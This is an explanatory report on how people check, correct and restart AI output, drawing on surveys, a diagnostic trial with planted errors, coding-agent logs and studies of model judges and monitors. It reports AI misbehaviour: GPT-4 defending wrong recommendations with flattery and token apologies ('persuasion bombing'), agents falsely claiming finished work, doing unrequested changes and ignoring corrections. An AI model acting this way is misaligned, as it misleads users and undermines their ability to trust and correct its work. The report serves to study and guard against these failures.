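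All these numbers are self-reports, and the researchers didn't look at the output. The survey therefore can't show whether any participant missed an error, or whether those who said they had checked did it well. The researchers also gave everyone examples of critical thinking before asking about it, which made the questions clearer but may have encouraged people to recognise it in their own behaviour. The survey also can't show that confidence causes carelessness. People may be confident in AI on the tasks where it rarely goes wrong, in which case checking less would be reasonable.

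### Doctors with faulty advice

To find out whether wrong advice changes what professionals do, researchers have to control who gets it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so they should have been harder to mislead than most users.

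The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, were offered the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group an answer came from then graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

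The doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with partly faulty ones.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no inserted error. If the doctors did as well as the first group on those cases, their leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the faulty ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses in the faulty cases may have come from doctors who never read the advice rather than from doctors who caught the error.

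Doctors in the trial did worse with faulty recommendations than with sound ones, despite their training. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given faulty recommendations would have done better without them. Good recommendations may have raised the first group's scores, while the second group lost that help in three cases. Some of the difference would then come from missing good advice, and only the rest from following bad advice. The trial also used written cases with deliberately planted errors, and a model's own mistakes could be easier or harder to spot.

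The order in which people see things may matter too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports research in which both doctors and members of the public deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. This matters for the normal use of chat assistants, because people often ask the model first and start thinking when the answer arrives. Similarly, when an agent falsely reports that it has finished the work, the user usually reads that report before opening any of the files.

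### When the user does object

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of consultants who, unlike most of the users discussed so far, challenged the model. The 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when a consultant questioned the model's suggestion.

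GPT-4 often kept its original recommendation and defended it more strongly. At first it added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

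In some replies, GPT-4 told a consultant that their assessment was right, or apologised for an error and presented it as minor, and then supported the same recommendation as before. A tired user might take the apology as a sign that the problem had been fixed. In other replies, GPT-4 suggested that the consultant hadn't supplied the necessary data. The researchers object that GPT-4 kept its recommendation even when it was wrong, though a model should do so when the recommendation is right and the challenge is weak.

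Stackpole (2026), in the Harvard Business Review article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants in the study at 244, while Walsh describes 72. Both figures could be right if 72 of the 244 tried to check the model's answers, which would fit Walsh's description.

Stephen Downes, writing about the study on his website, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of what the researchers call persuasion could be a fair defence of a reasonable choice. He also thinks that models told to validate an answer just imitate how people respond to the same request. That may well be true, but it wouldn't help the consultant much, because people asked to justify a recommendation often look for reasons to keep it.

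The logs are better evidence than a survey of what GPT-4 wrote, because they record it directly, but they are weaker evidence that its answers persuaded the consultants. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says the person ends up persuaded, or worn down enough to accept the output. Walsh's article gives no count of the consultants who gave in, and no comparison with consultants whose model admitted its mistakes. Still, a model asked "are you sure?" may give a longer, more confident answer with extra figures even when its recommendation is bad, as GPT-4 did.

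## Checks that catch failures

To check whether an answer is right, the user must compare it with something outside the answer, such as a cited source, the original document, a fresh calculation or another person's knowledge. Each kind of comparison catches some failures and misses others.

| Check | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for sense | Irrelevant, overcomplicated or self-contradictory answers | False statements that sound normal, and omissions |
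| Running or testing the result | Faulty code, missing setup steps, files that won't open, false completion reports | Faults in situations that nobody tried |
| Opening each cited source | Fabricated sources, and real ones that don't support the claim | Claims without a source, and anything important that the answer left out |
| Recomputing figures | Wrong sums, and formulas that cover the wrong cells | Correct sums of wrong numbers |
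| Comparing versions line by line | Lost or altered content, unrequested changes, a "new" version identical to the old one | Errors that were already in the old version |
| Checking the list of requirements | Incomplete answers and broken constraints | Poor quality, and requirements that the user forgot to list |
| Asking an expert | Poor professional quality, and errors that look plausible to an outsider | Details that the expert has no time to check |

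Reading an answer to see whether it makes sense is the quickest check and probably the most used, but it depends entirely on what the reader already knows. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes two ways it can fail. People may not know what a good answer would look like, and when something goes wrong, they may not recognise the failure or be able to trace its cause. The PowerPoint user who searched for a "Zigzag" menu option and then doubted themselves had the second problem. People working outside their own field therefore need the other checks most.

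### A contract summary

Suppose a model condenses a 40-page supply contract to one page and gives a clause number after each statement. According to the summary, either side can end the contract with 30 days' notice under clause 14, but the clause allows this only after the first year. Thirty days is a normal notice period, so a user who checks only whether the summary makes sense won't notice the error. Opening the clause takes a minute and exposes it, provided the user reads past the words "30 days".

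This check can't find what the summary leaves out. If the contract renews automatically every January and the summary doesn't mention it, the user has no clause number to follow. To catch omissions, the user can list what the summary ought to cover (length, renewal, notice, price increases, limits on liability) before reading it, then look for each point in the contract itself. A lawyer may add points the user wouldn't have thought of and notice when an ordinary-looking clause has an unusual effect.

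In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities interviewed 19 heavy users of language models. One of them, a corporate lawyer, described a sensible way to divide this work. He used a model to find the regulations likely to matter, which had previously taken a lot of searching, and then examined the specific rules himself.

### A spreadsheet, and the arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose a model copies 200 figures from invoices into a spreadsheet and gets 2 of them wrong. The user picks 20 figures at random and compares them with the invoices. The chance that both errors are among the 180 unchecked figures is 180/200 × 179/199, or about 81%, so the user has only about a 19% chance of finding at least one error.

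Checking more figures only slowly raises the chance of finding an error. The user would have to check 59 of the 200 figures for a 50% chance, and 155 for a 95% chance.

An error in a small sample is a reason to check every figure, not just correct the one found. A sample of 20 has about a 1% chance of containing both wrong figures, so around 95% of users who find one error will have missed the other.

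Spot checks are much better at detecting common errors than rare ones. If 20 of the 200 figures were wrong, the same sample of 20 would contain at least one of them about 89% of the time. A clean sample is therefore evidence that the spreadsheet isn't full of mistakes. But about 27 figures would have to be wrong before the chance of a clean sample fell to 5%.

A user who checks only a sample of the work can easily miss rare, severe errors like those that caused most of the damage in DELEGATE-52, the test of repeated document edits. Catching them requires checking everything, which in practice means running an automated comparison or test.

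The simplest check that covers every invoice is to compare the spreadsheet's total with the accounting system's. This catches a single wrong amount, but not two errors that cancel out or a correct amount in the wrong category. Comparing the totals for each category catches more of these errors. Counting the rows finds missing entries but not wrong ones. If the accounting system can export its records, the user can match the two lists by invoice number and have the spreadsheet program flag every difference.

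Line-by-line comparison works best when the edit was small. If a model has sorted a ledger into twelve files, nearly every line has moved, and the comparison will flag almost all of them. The user can still merge the twelve files, sort the merged file and the original the same way, and compare their contents.

### A code change

Programmers have an advantage in catching failures because they can write tests that run automatically after every change, but these tests can miss serious failures. In *The Verification Problem*, Brown describes having two coding agents rebuild part of one of his products, with tests covering all of it. Every test passed, but when he went through the product by hand, he found that the part that earned money was broken because a new customer without a subscription couldn't sign up.

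A test covers only a situation that someone thought of. "Full coverage" usually means that the tests run every line of the code, not that they try everything a customer might do. An agent that has misunderstood the code can also write a test with the same misunderstanding, like the agent that expected 1961 from a function that correctly returned 1936. The user should therefore decide what the most important tests have to show, even if an agent writes them.

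Fahn and Li, in a commentary from the University of Hong Kong, argue that reviewing code line by line made sense when people wrote it at human speed but no longer scales. They say good software teams put the effort in earlier, by specifying what counts as correct and building tests and constraints around it. Brown's experience is a single case, but it shows a weakness in this approach, because his tests evidently didn't check that a new customer could join. He can now add that test, and every later rebuild will have to pass it.

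A line-by-line comparison still shows how much an agent has changed. If a developer asks an agent to make one database column accept empty values and the comparison lists changes in 30 files, something has probably gone wrong, and the developer can see this without reading the code.

### Why checking is hard work

Checking takes mental effort, which researchers call the verification burden. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (November 2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, defines it as the mental effort of trying to regain authority over work that a person has partly handed to a system while remaining responsible for the result. The Kansas Press Association republished her essay from The Conversation. For the term, she cites a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems.

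Feigh traces the underlying problem to the cognitive engineer David Woods, who wrote in 1985 about a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an automated system makes the practical decisions but a person still has to answer for them. An accountant who signs off on a model's spreadsheet is in this position, since the client will blame the accountant for a wrong total.

People usually know when something they are making is finished or at least good enough, but checking has no such natural end. The user doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. The spreadsheet user who has found 20 correct figures therefore can't tell whether the search is complete or stopped too early. A complete comparison does have an end, which removes much of this uncertainty, but only for the errors it can detect.

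Feigh compares the task to airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. If the comparison holds, better models could make careful reading harder to sustain, because someone who has read fifty good pages probably reads the next one faster. A program that compares two files applies the same check however rare the mistakes are.

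Checking also uses different abilities from writing. A review of 86 studies, cited by Feigh, found that people remember what they produced themselves far better than what they only read. An analyst who built a forecast by hand may remember that March was an unusual month, while someone who only read the model's forecast has less knowledge to check it against.

A user who finds an error has to correct it and then check again. Feigh reports research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake in an AI suggestion when the fix took more effort. Checking can also feel pointless, since an hour of it may turn up no errors. Feigh argues that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted output should give them the time, training and authority to check it. This is her opinion, but it follows fairly directly from the problem she describes, and it explains why telling people to "check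 everything" is rarely enough.

### Source links, warnings and self-review

Checking is tiring, but a model can reduce the work by linking to its sources, particularly to the exact passage. If the link leads only to a 60-page document, the user still has to find the passage. One developer told Rethink Priorities about a system he had built for an insurance company. It monitored customers' calls, found the relevant parts of the policy documents and marked where each one came from, so that the person handling the call could look it up. Even a precise link proves only that the source exists, as the errors of the 2024 legal research tools showed.

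A model's explanation of its answer can also help users catch mistakes, but perhaps not on the questions where they need help. People who can't judge an answer often can't judge the reasoning behind it either. Feigh cites a study in which a model's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

Many chat assistants display a general notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help anyone find the wrong one. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults and found that participants disliked such general warnings but responded better to advice to check the results.

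A user can ask the model to mark every statement it is unsure of. The marks are useful, but unmarked statements can still be wrong, because models often guess without admitting it. The user can also ask the same question in several new conversations and compare the answers. If three conversations give three different dates, at least two of the dates are wrong. Researchers have built error-detection methods on this idea. Three identical dates are weaker evidence that the date is right, because a model that has learned a wrong fact may well repeat it every time.

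When a model reviews its own work in the same conversation, the original answer and every argument for it are still in the context. GPT-4's replies to the consultants who questioned it show how the review can turn into a defence of the first answer. Earlier research cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also found that models favour text they wrote themselves. The user can remove the earlier arguments by starting a new conversation and pasting in only the task and the result, though the model may still favour its own text.

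### Asking a second model

How much a second model's review adds depends on whether the two models miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of the errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second model misses half of what the first one missed, 10% get past both, and if they miss the same errors, the second review adds nothing.

There is now fairly good evidence that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models and mostly uses multiple-choice questions, measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one set of results they did so about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random errors on questions with four options. The overlap was higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base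 model. The best model from another company is therefore probably a less independent checker than it seems, although it should still be better than one that shares a developer or base with the model being checked.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others, so two good models could both choose the closest wrong answer without sharing a deeper fault. Answering multiple-choice questions is also quite different from reviewing a contract.

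*When Does a Second Model Help?* is closer to ordinary use because it studies reviews. It compares reviewers in the same conversation, in a new conversation and on a different model. The findings of two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. A different model thus raised more new points, but running the same one again also raised many. The paper reports these numbers as overlap in all findings, not as a test of whether models share errors. The new findings could also be mostly false alarms.

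Evidence from grading is less encouraging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested general language models and specialised "decision models" on scoring work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the mistakes that one of the decision models had made with high confidence, even when they put more effort into the task. The cause isn't clear. The models may have read the criteria too literally or learned from similar data, and in some cases the human raters disagreed with each other.

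Laban and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 could judge document damage in DELEGATE-52. They took 9,851 documents that models had edited and restored, and asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how well each matched the original in meaning. The rank correlation between these ratings and the exact scores from their own programs was 0.634, where 1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.

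Some of those documents were easy to judge because they were much too short or too long. Among the roughly 4,600 within 20% of the original's length, the correlation fell to 0.474, so GPT-5.4's ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the exact scores. Simple measures of how much text two documents share did nearly as well, at about 0.40. The model judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly when they looked much like the originals. A user who asks a model whether a document is still the same may therefore get a reassuring answer when the damage is hard to see.

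The task was in one respect easier than most checking at work, because the judge had the undamaged original. But the judge had to give a single rating. A user could instead ask for a list of every difference, which is easier to verify and might work better. Some of the disagreement may also come from errors in the scoring programs, and newer models may judge more accurately than GPT-5.4. Laban and colleagues found the judge too expensive for their experiment, but at about $4 for 1,000 judgements, a user pays less than half a cent for each.

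These results suggest using a second model to find possible errors rather than to approve the work. The user can check a specific finding, such as that clause 14 applies only after the first year, by reading the clause, but learns much less from a report of no problems.

### The report on managers who check AI with AI

*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026), published in the trade publication IT Pro in November, reports that UK business leaders were using one AI to check another. The headline calls this an accident waiting to happen. The report is based on a survey by GWI, which sells data about consumers and has an interest in the message. GWI's page *The AI trust problem* warns companies that poor data makes AI products unreliable and offers its own data as the solution.

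In the survey, 56% of the leaders said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. This figure covers AI insights in general, including those that nobody checked, so it does not measure how often checking AI with AI fails. It also includes only leaders who noticed the error and admitted it. The survey is some evidence that AI is used to check AI, but the tests of model judges are much better evidence of how well this works.

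Woollacott's article also contains a small error. It gives the share of leaders who reported financial losses as "more than half (26%)". Someone reading for sense can catch this because the two numbers are side by side, but someone who copied only the words would double the figure.

### How often people check

Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output, partly because they ask different questions. Most also come from companies with something to sell. Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google, which makes AI models, and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed the general public in May 2025. About 75% of the people who answered their question about checking said they did it at least some of the time, for example by comparing the output with other online sources. Only 46% of those surveyed used AI for work.

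*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure seems to come from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, described in LeoDex's *KPMG*, that the consulting firm KPMG carried out with the University of Melbourne. This doesn't contradict the 75% figure, because someone who checks most answers but once sent an email unchecked belongs in both groups.

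In a survey by Glean, which sells AI software to companies, 37% of AI users in the UK and 36% in the US said they sometimes pass on AI-assisted work that they haven't fully checked (*The UK's AI policies are stronger than its verification habits*).

Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports that 99% of 1,000 UK decision-makers surveyed said they spend at least some time each week checking AI output. Their responses ranged from a quick sense check (18%) to redoing some or all of the task by hand (20%), and 18% mentioned ignoring the output altogether. DIGIT links the survey to UnlikelyAI, an AI company that used it to estimate what checking costs British businesses.

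The most worrying result comes from a survey by Databox, which sells business analytics software. The survey asked business users to check an analysis containing errors. Only 5% caught all of them, and 14% reported an error that wasn't there. Databox benefits if companies distrust AI analysis done without a product like its own, and the result depends heavily on how well the errors were hidden. Still, the survey measured whether people find errors, which can't be measured by asking about their habits.

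*Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) found a similar result among university students, who strongly supported checking AI output but reported less improvement in their ability to judge its accuracy. Some had good methods. One student, after receiving invented references, began asking for a link to every paper and checking that it existed. Another counted things by hand after catching a wrong total. But a third took agreement between different AI tools as confirmation, which is risky if the tools make the same mistakes.

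People with good checking habits can't always keep to them. Participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of hackathons (events where teams build software in a day or two), said they sometimes lacked the knowledge to judge the AI's output. They also had to build and present in the same few hours, and checking seems to have been among the first things they dropped.

The Rethink Priorities interviews, which Open Philanthropy funded, suggest that heavy users often manage without much of a system for catching errors. Almost none of the 19 described a highly systematic one. Some said that the model failed to give useful help half the time or more, but they lost little time because they found out quickly. If 50 of 100 requests fail and each failure takes a minute to spot, the user loses less than an hour, while one wrong figure that nobody spots can do much more harm. Nine of the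 19 worked in data science or engineering, where bad code often fails as soon as someone runs it.

Another interviewee had moved into a cybersecurity job after his previous one disappeared, and relied almost entirely on a model both to propose security checks and to validate them. A security check that overlooks a weakness produces no error message, so he might not discover the weakness until someone broke in.

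## Repairing a failed result or giving up on the model

When a check reveals a failure, the user can ask the model to repair the result, repair it by hand or finish the task another way. In the web page sessions, the researchers recorded what people did after each failed answer, including when some of them stopped asking the model.

### Seven responses to a failed answer

Tie and colleagues sorted these reactions into seven types. They judged from the recordings which failures each type helped with, but didn't calculate success rates.

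Splitting the task into smaller requests was the most common response, with 32 uses by 19 of the 26 participants. It often produced clearer answers and helped with missing preconditions and with incomplete or overwhelming answers. However, ChatGPT sometimes lost track of how the parts depended on each other, and participants had to fit the pieces together themselves.

In 25 cases, participants reworded the prompt without adding information. This occasionally helped when an answer contained an error or had lost the context, but it rarely fixed a deeper error. ChatGPT could give a different wrong answer just as confidently. Even when rewording seems to work, the improvement may be due to chance, since repeating the same request can also produce a better answer.

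Adding context, such as more of the existing code, was less common (16 uses). It improved some answers, but even experienced participants found the effect hard to predict, because ChatGPT often failed to use the new information in later answers.

Participants pointed out a mistake 21 times. Tie and colleagues don't say separately how well this worked.

Debugging by hand also came up 21 times. Participants ran the code, found the gap or bug and corrected it themselves. This worked better than asking the model again when the answer was incomplete or erroneous, or when preconditions were missing. The equivalent in an office would be writing the missing paragraph or correcting the formula. Repairing a result by hand only works for people who can find the fault, and the student with the missing software package could not.

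In 17 cases, participants switched to another part of the task. Switching doesn't repair the failed result, but it can keep one difficult detail from taking up the whole session. Seven people carried on with results they found unsatisfactory.

The least common response was to consult another source (6 uses), which helped most with vague or exploratory questions. One participant looked for styling ideas in Google's image search because pictures were more useful than step-by-step instructions. In the later sessions with GPT-5.1, a developer used Google's suggested searches to find the technical words that their question lacked. Three of the five original professionals turned to other sources, but only two of the students did. (Another count in the same paper gives three people in total.)

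The six developers who used GPT-5.1 most often debugged by hand (14 times) or added context (13 times). They pointed out mistakes only 5 times.

### Which corrections work

A much larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how well pointing out mistakes works. The researchers analysed 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude website, using labels that a model had assigned. About half contained friction, which they define as anything that slows the user's progress, from a vague request to an invented fact.

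Friction was productive in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% where they asked for a simpler answer, and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request did worse, with unproductive friction in 19.8% of cases, and in 40.4% when the user removed an image before rewording.

"Productive" here means that the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. Nobody checked whether the final answer was right. A user who corrects a fact has also clarified something, which probably raises the score for corrections. People who can challenge a model's reasoning tend to know the subject, so a beginner who copies the tactic may not do as well.

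There is firmer evidence that a correction should name the next step. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* reports a 2026 experiment with five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. In one part, a service refused an agent's request because the service had received too many requests. When the error message said only to wait before retrying, the agents recovered in 6% of trials on average. When it said to wait a few seconds and named the action to repeat, the recovery rate rose by 82 percentage points.

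This test was narrow, and the message came from software, not a person. But both messages were correct, and only the second stated the next action. For the contract summary with the wrong notice period, "check the notice period" is like the first message. A correction like the second would be "clause 14 applies only after the first year, so correct that sentence and leave the rest alone".

The user's correction can itself be wrong. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested what happens when a user questions a model's answer. Claude corrected roughly a quarter of its wrong answers and kept most of its right ones, while GPT mostly kept its answers, right or wrong. Every model except GPT sometimes accepted a misleading correction. A user who only suspects an error should therefore check it before stating it as fact, because the model may replace a correct answer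 with a wrong one.

### When people want to stop

In the original web page sessions, 17 of the 26 participants wanted to stop using ChatGPT at some point. The paper's abstract says they abandoned it, but the number comes from an interview question about whether they had ever wanted to give up. The researchers compared the replies with the recordings.

Some people clearly stopped using ChatGPT. Almost 26 minutes into the session, after sending only two prompts, one professional said they didn't trust ChatGPT to fix minor things. They sent no more prompts and began editing by hand about two minutes later. Another participant stopped because they couldn't describe what they wanted, and then worked alone for about 19 minutes. The first person stopped after ChatGPT's answers had failed, but ChatGPT might have been able to help the second if they had managed to explain the request.

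Tie and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to find what was associated with wanting to stop. The odds of wanting to stop were about 11 times as high with unhelpful answers as with helpful ones, and about three times as high with partially helpful ones.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% probability means odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). Eleven times those odds is 2.75, which corresponds to a probability of about 73%, less than four times the original 20%. If the starting probability were 50%, the same increase in odds would raise it to about 92%, which is less than double.

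The estimate is also imprecise, and its standard error gives a plausible range of roughly 4 to 32 times the odds. The researchers asked each person about giving up only once and applied that reply to every part of the person's task. The result therefore can't show that a particular bad answer made somebody want to stop.

Each additional prompt was associated with about 17% lower odds of wanting to stop, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 45%. This doesn't show that persistence helps, because wanting to stop could affect the number of prompts instead. People have a reason to keep asking when they get useful answers, and they send no more prompts once they give up.

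*MonitrLLM* (2026), which combined chat transcripts with users' own reports of the outcome, found what looks like the opposite. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 2.5 times as often as those with a single message. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, compared with 3.12 for successful ones. Difficult tasks probably explain much of this, because they need more messages and fail more often. A user can't tell from either study whether the next prompt will help.

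Tie and colleagues found no significant relationship between wanting to stop and how complete the web page was, although a study this small could easily miss one.

### Correcting again or starting afresh

Researchers can test whether another correction is worth trying by giving a model several attempts at the same problem. Adnan and Kuhn (2025) did this in *The Debugging Decay Index* with 18 models and a set of short Python exercises. After each failure, the model got feedback and tried to fix its code.

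The paper models the falling value of each attempt as E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the share of exercises solved at the first try, t is the number of debugging attempts and λ is the rate of decline. For Microsoft's Phi-4, λ was about 0.77, so each attempt achieved a little less than half as much as the one before (e^(−0.77) ≈ 0.46). Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

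This doesn't prove that the conversation itself was making the models worse. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) points out that a capable model solves the manageable problems early and leaves the hard ones for later attempts, so results would decline even if every attempt were equally good.

A second experiment deals with this objection better. Adnan and Kuhn gave nine models six attempts in total. In some runs, they cleared the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem. They tried two restart points for each model, and restarting beat carrying on in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The largest gain was for the small Llama 3.1, which solved 82.3% of exercises, up from 72.6%. Models that already solved more than 90% gained at most about three points, and one of them did slightly worse with the earlier restart.

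Most of the models were small, all are now old, and the exercises were much simpler than most work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every exercise within about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure. Still, the finding fits research on long conversations, in which models settled on an early misunderstanding and struggled to recover. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that models may rely too heavily on incorrect earlier turns in a conversation. That is a good reason to leave the failed answers out of a new conversation.

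People seem to restart rarely. Shao and colleagues found restarts in only 0.8% of the conversations with friction, but they could count only restarts within the same chat, so they missed anyone who opened a new one.

### How failures end in real coding sessions

Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.33% of the failure episodes in software developers' session logs. More may have been resolved, because developers are more likely to complain that something is broken than to confirm that it now works, and the logs don't record what they did outside the chat.

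Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49% and without being asked in 2.99%. In the remaining 5.52%, the developer took over. The small share of unprompted corrections is weak evidence of how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an error that the agent fixed before the developer objected would normally be missing from the data.

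Who corrected a failure depended somewhat on its type. Agents corrected themselves most often after faulty commands (20.21%), which usually produce an error message at once. Developers took over most often when the agent had done unrequested extra work (13.33%). Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse.

Some of those logs came from an early release of a collection that has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

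That is far more pushback than the one objection in every 20 command-line messages that Tang and colleagues found. But Baumann and colleagues include any message that redirects the agent or supplies missing information, while Tang and colleagues counted only objections to a departure from what the developer wanted. Much of the 46% is therefore probably ordinary steering.

Baumann and colleagues also found that about 59% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. Developers deleted most of the rest. They may sometimes delete good code, such as when they ask for two designs and keep one. But sessions in which a developer throws away everything never reach the collection, so the true share of committed lines is probably lower.

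In the April 2026 release, the share was 44%. Agents may have improved since then, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the number of projects more than tripled and the mix of agents changed.

Repeating a correction can be futile. In one of the least successful sessions, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite several corrections from the user, because it never checked whether its assumption about the setting was right.

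### Agents that recover from their own errors

The command-line tests by Zhao and colleagues showed that agents can recover from an early mistake if they act on the signs of error. Such signs appeared about as often in the failed runs (72%) as in the successful ones (74%).

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting how long an agent spends on a repair. The medians don't provide an exact cut-off, because half of the successful recoveries took at least 5 steps, but a long repair is a reason to question the diagnosis. Runs in which the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after the point of no recovery.

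Engineers at Meta have tried to automate this kind of intervention. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model regularly reads what a coding agent has done. If the second model finds that the agent is ignoring instructions, repeating itself or misusing a tool, it adds a correction to the agent's context. For example, it may tell an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file to use the copy it already has.

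Agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. These rates overstate how well the interventions worked. Recovery meant that the particular misbehaviour stopped and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps, not that it finished the task correctly. Also, some runs had only one intervention because the first one worked, and some agents would have recovered without help.

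A 15-day trial in which half the traffic used the system gives a better idea of its value. The improvements were real but small. Engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often per session, and failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of runs that hadn't recovered and found that the most common reason (37%) was that the agent had ignored the correction. Similarly, when an agent ignores a person's clear instruction, repeating it may not help.

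### An order for trying repairs

The evidence suggests trying repairs in the order below. None of these studies tested the whole sequence, and some steps have much better support than others.

| Step | What the user does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save | Keeps a copy of the last good version where the model can't change it | Judgement, based on cases of lost files |
| 2. Name the failure | States in a sentence what is wrong and where | Indirect: Zhao and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on the wrong problem |
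| 3. Supply what was missing | Adds the file, fact or requirement that the model lacked | Tested: clearer instructions helped the desktop agents of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| 4. Correct once or twice | Says what to change and what to leave alone | Partly tested: Adnan and Kuhn measured falling returns on coding exercises, but the limit of two is judgement |
| 5. Restart with a full brief | Opens a new conversation with the saved version and every requirement, but without the failed answers | Tested on coding exercises, and consistent with the simulated conversations of Laban and colleagues |
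| 6. Take over | Finishes by hand, or with another source or person | Judgement |

Users don't always need every step. Someone who sees an agent deleting files should stop it before doing anything else, and a single wrong figure is usually quicker to correct by hand.

A small calculation can help a user decide when to take over. Suppose another attempt takes 5 minutes, including checking the answer, and doing the work by hand takes 20. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, trying it first takes 5 + (1 − p) × 20 minutes on average. That is less than 20 minutes only if p is above 25%, which is the time the attempt takes divided by the time the work takes by hand.

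If the first correction had a 60% chance of working and the chance halved each time, the second would have a 30% chance and the third 15%. Only the first two would be worth trying. These chances are invented, and a user can only guess at the real ones. For a task that takes five hours by hand, even a 15% chance would be worth 5 minutes, but a restart would probably be a better use of that time than a third correction. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, which is one reason to save a copy first.

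### A conference timetable

Suppose an events coordinator has a timetable for a two-day conference, with 24 sessions in three rooms. One speaker can now come only on the second day. The coordinator asks a chat assistant to move the speaker's talk and rearrange the other sessions as needed. The new timetable has only 23 sessions, and one person is scheduled in two rooms at 11 o'clock.

The coordinator first saves the original timetable under another name, then compares the two versions and finds that a session on school gardens has disappeared. The double booking has a different cause. The person is speaking in one room and chairing a session in the other, but the assistant never had the file that lists the chairs.

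So the coordinator pastes in the list and asks the assistant to put the school gardens session back, make sure nobody has to speak and chair at the same time, and move as few sessions as possible. The next version has all 24 sessions and no double bookings, but it puts the largest workshop in the smallest room. The assistant didn't have the room sizes either, so the coordinator adds them in a second correction. The new version moves the workshop to a bigger room but leaves out a different session.

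A third correction might work, but the conversation now contains three faulty timetables, and a fault the coordinator had already corrected has reappeared elsewhere. The coordinator opens a new conversation and gives the assistant the original timetable, the list of chairs, the room sizes and the one change originally needed. The coordinator also tells the assistant to keep all 24 sessions and list every session that moves.

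This version is nearly right, but one of the four sessions it moves now clashes with a speaker's train home, which the coordinator hadn't thought to mention. Swapping that session with another by hand takes two minutes, less than explaining the problem and checking a whole new timetable. The coordinator makes the swap, then recounts the sessions and rechecks the speakers and chairs in each time slot, because a manual change can also cause a double booking.

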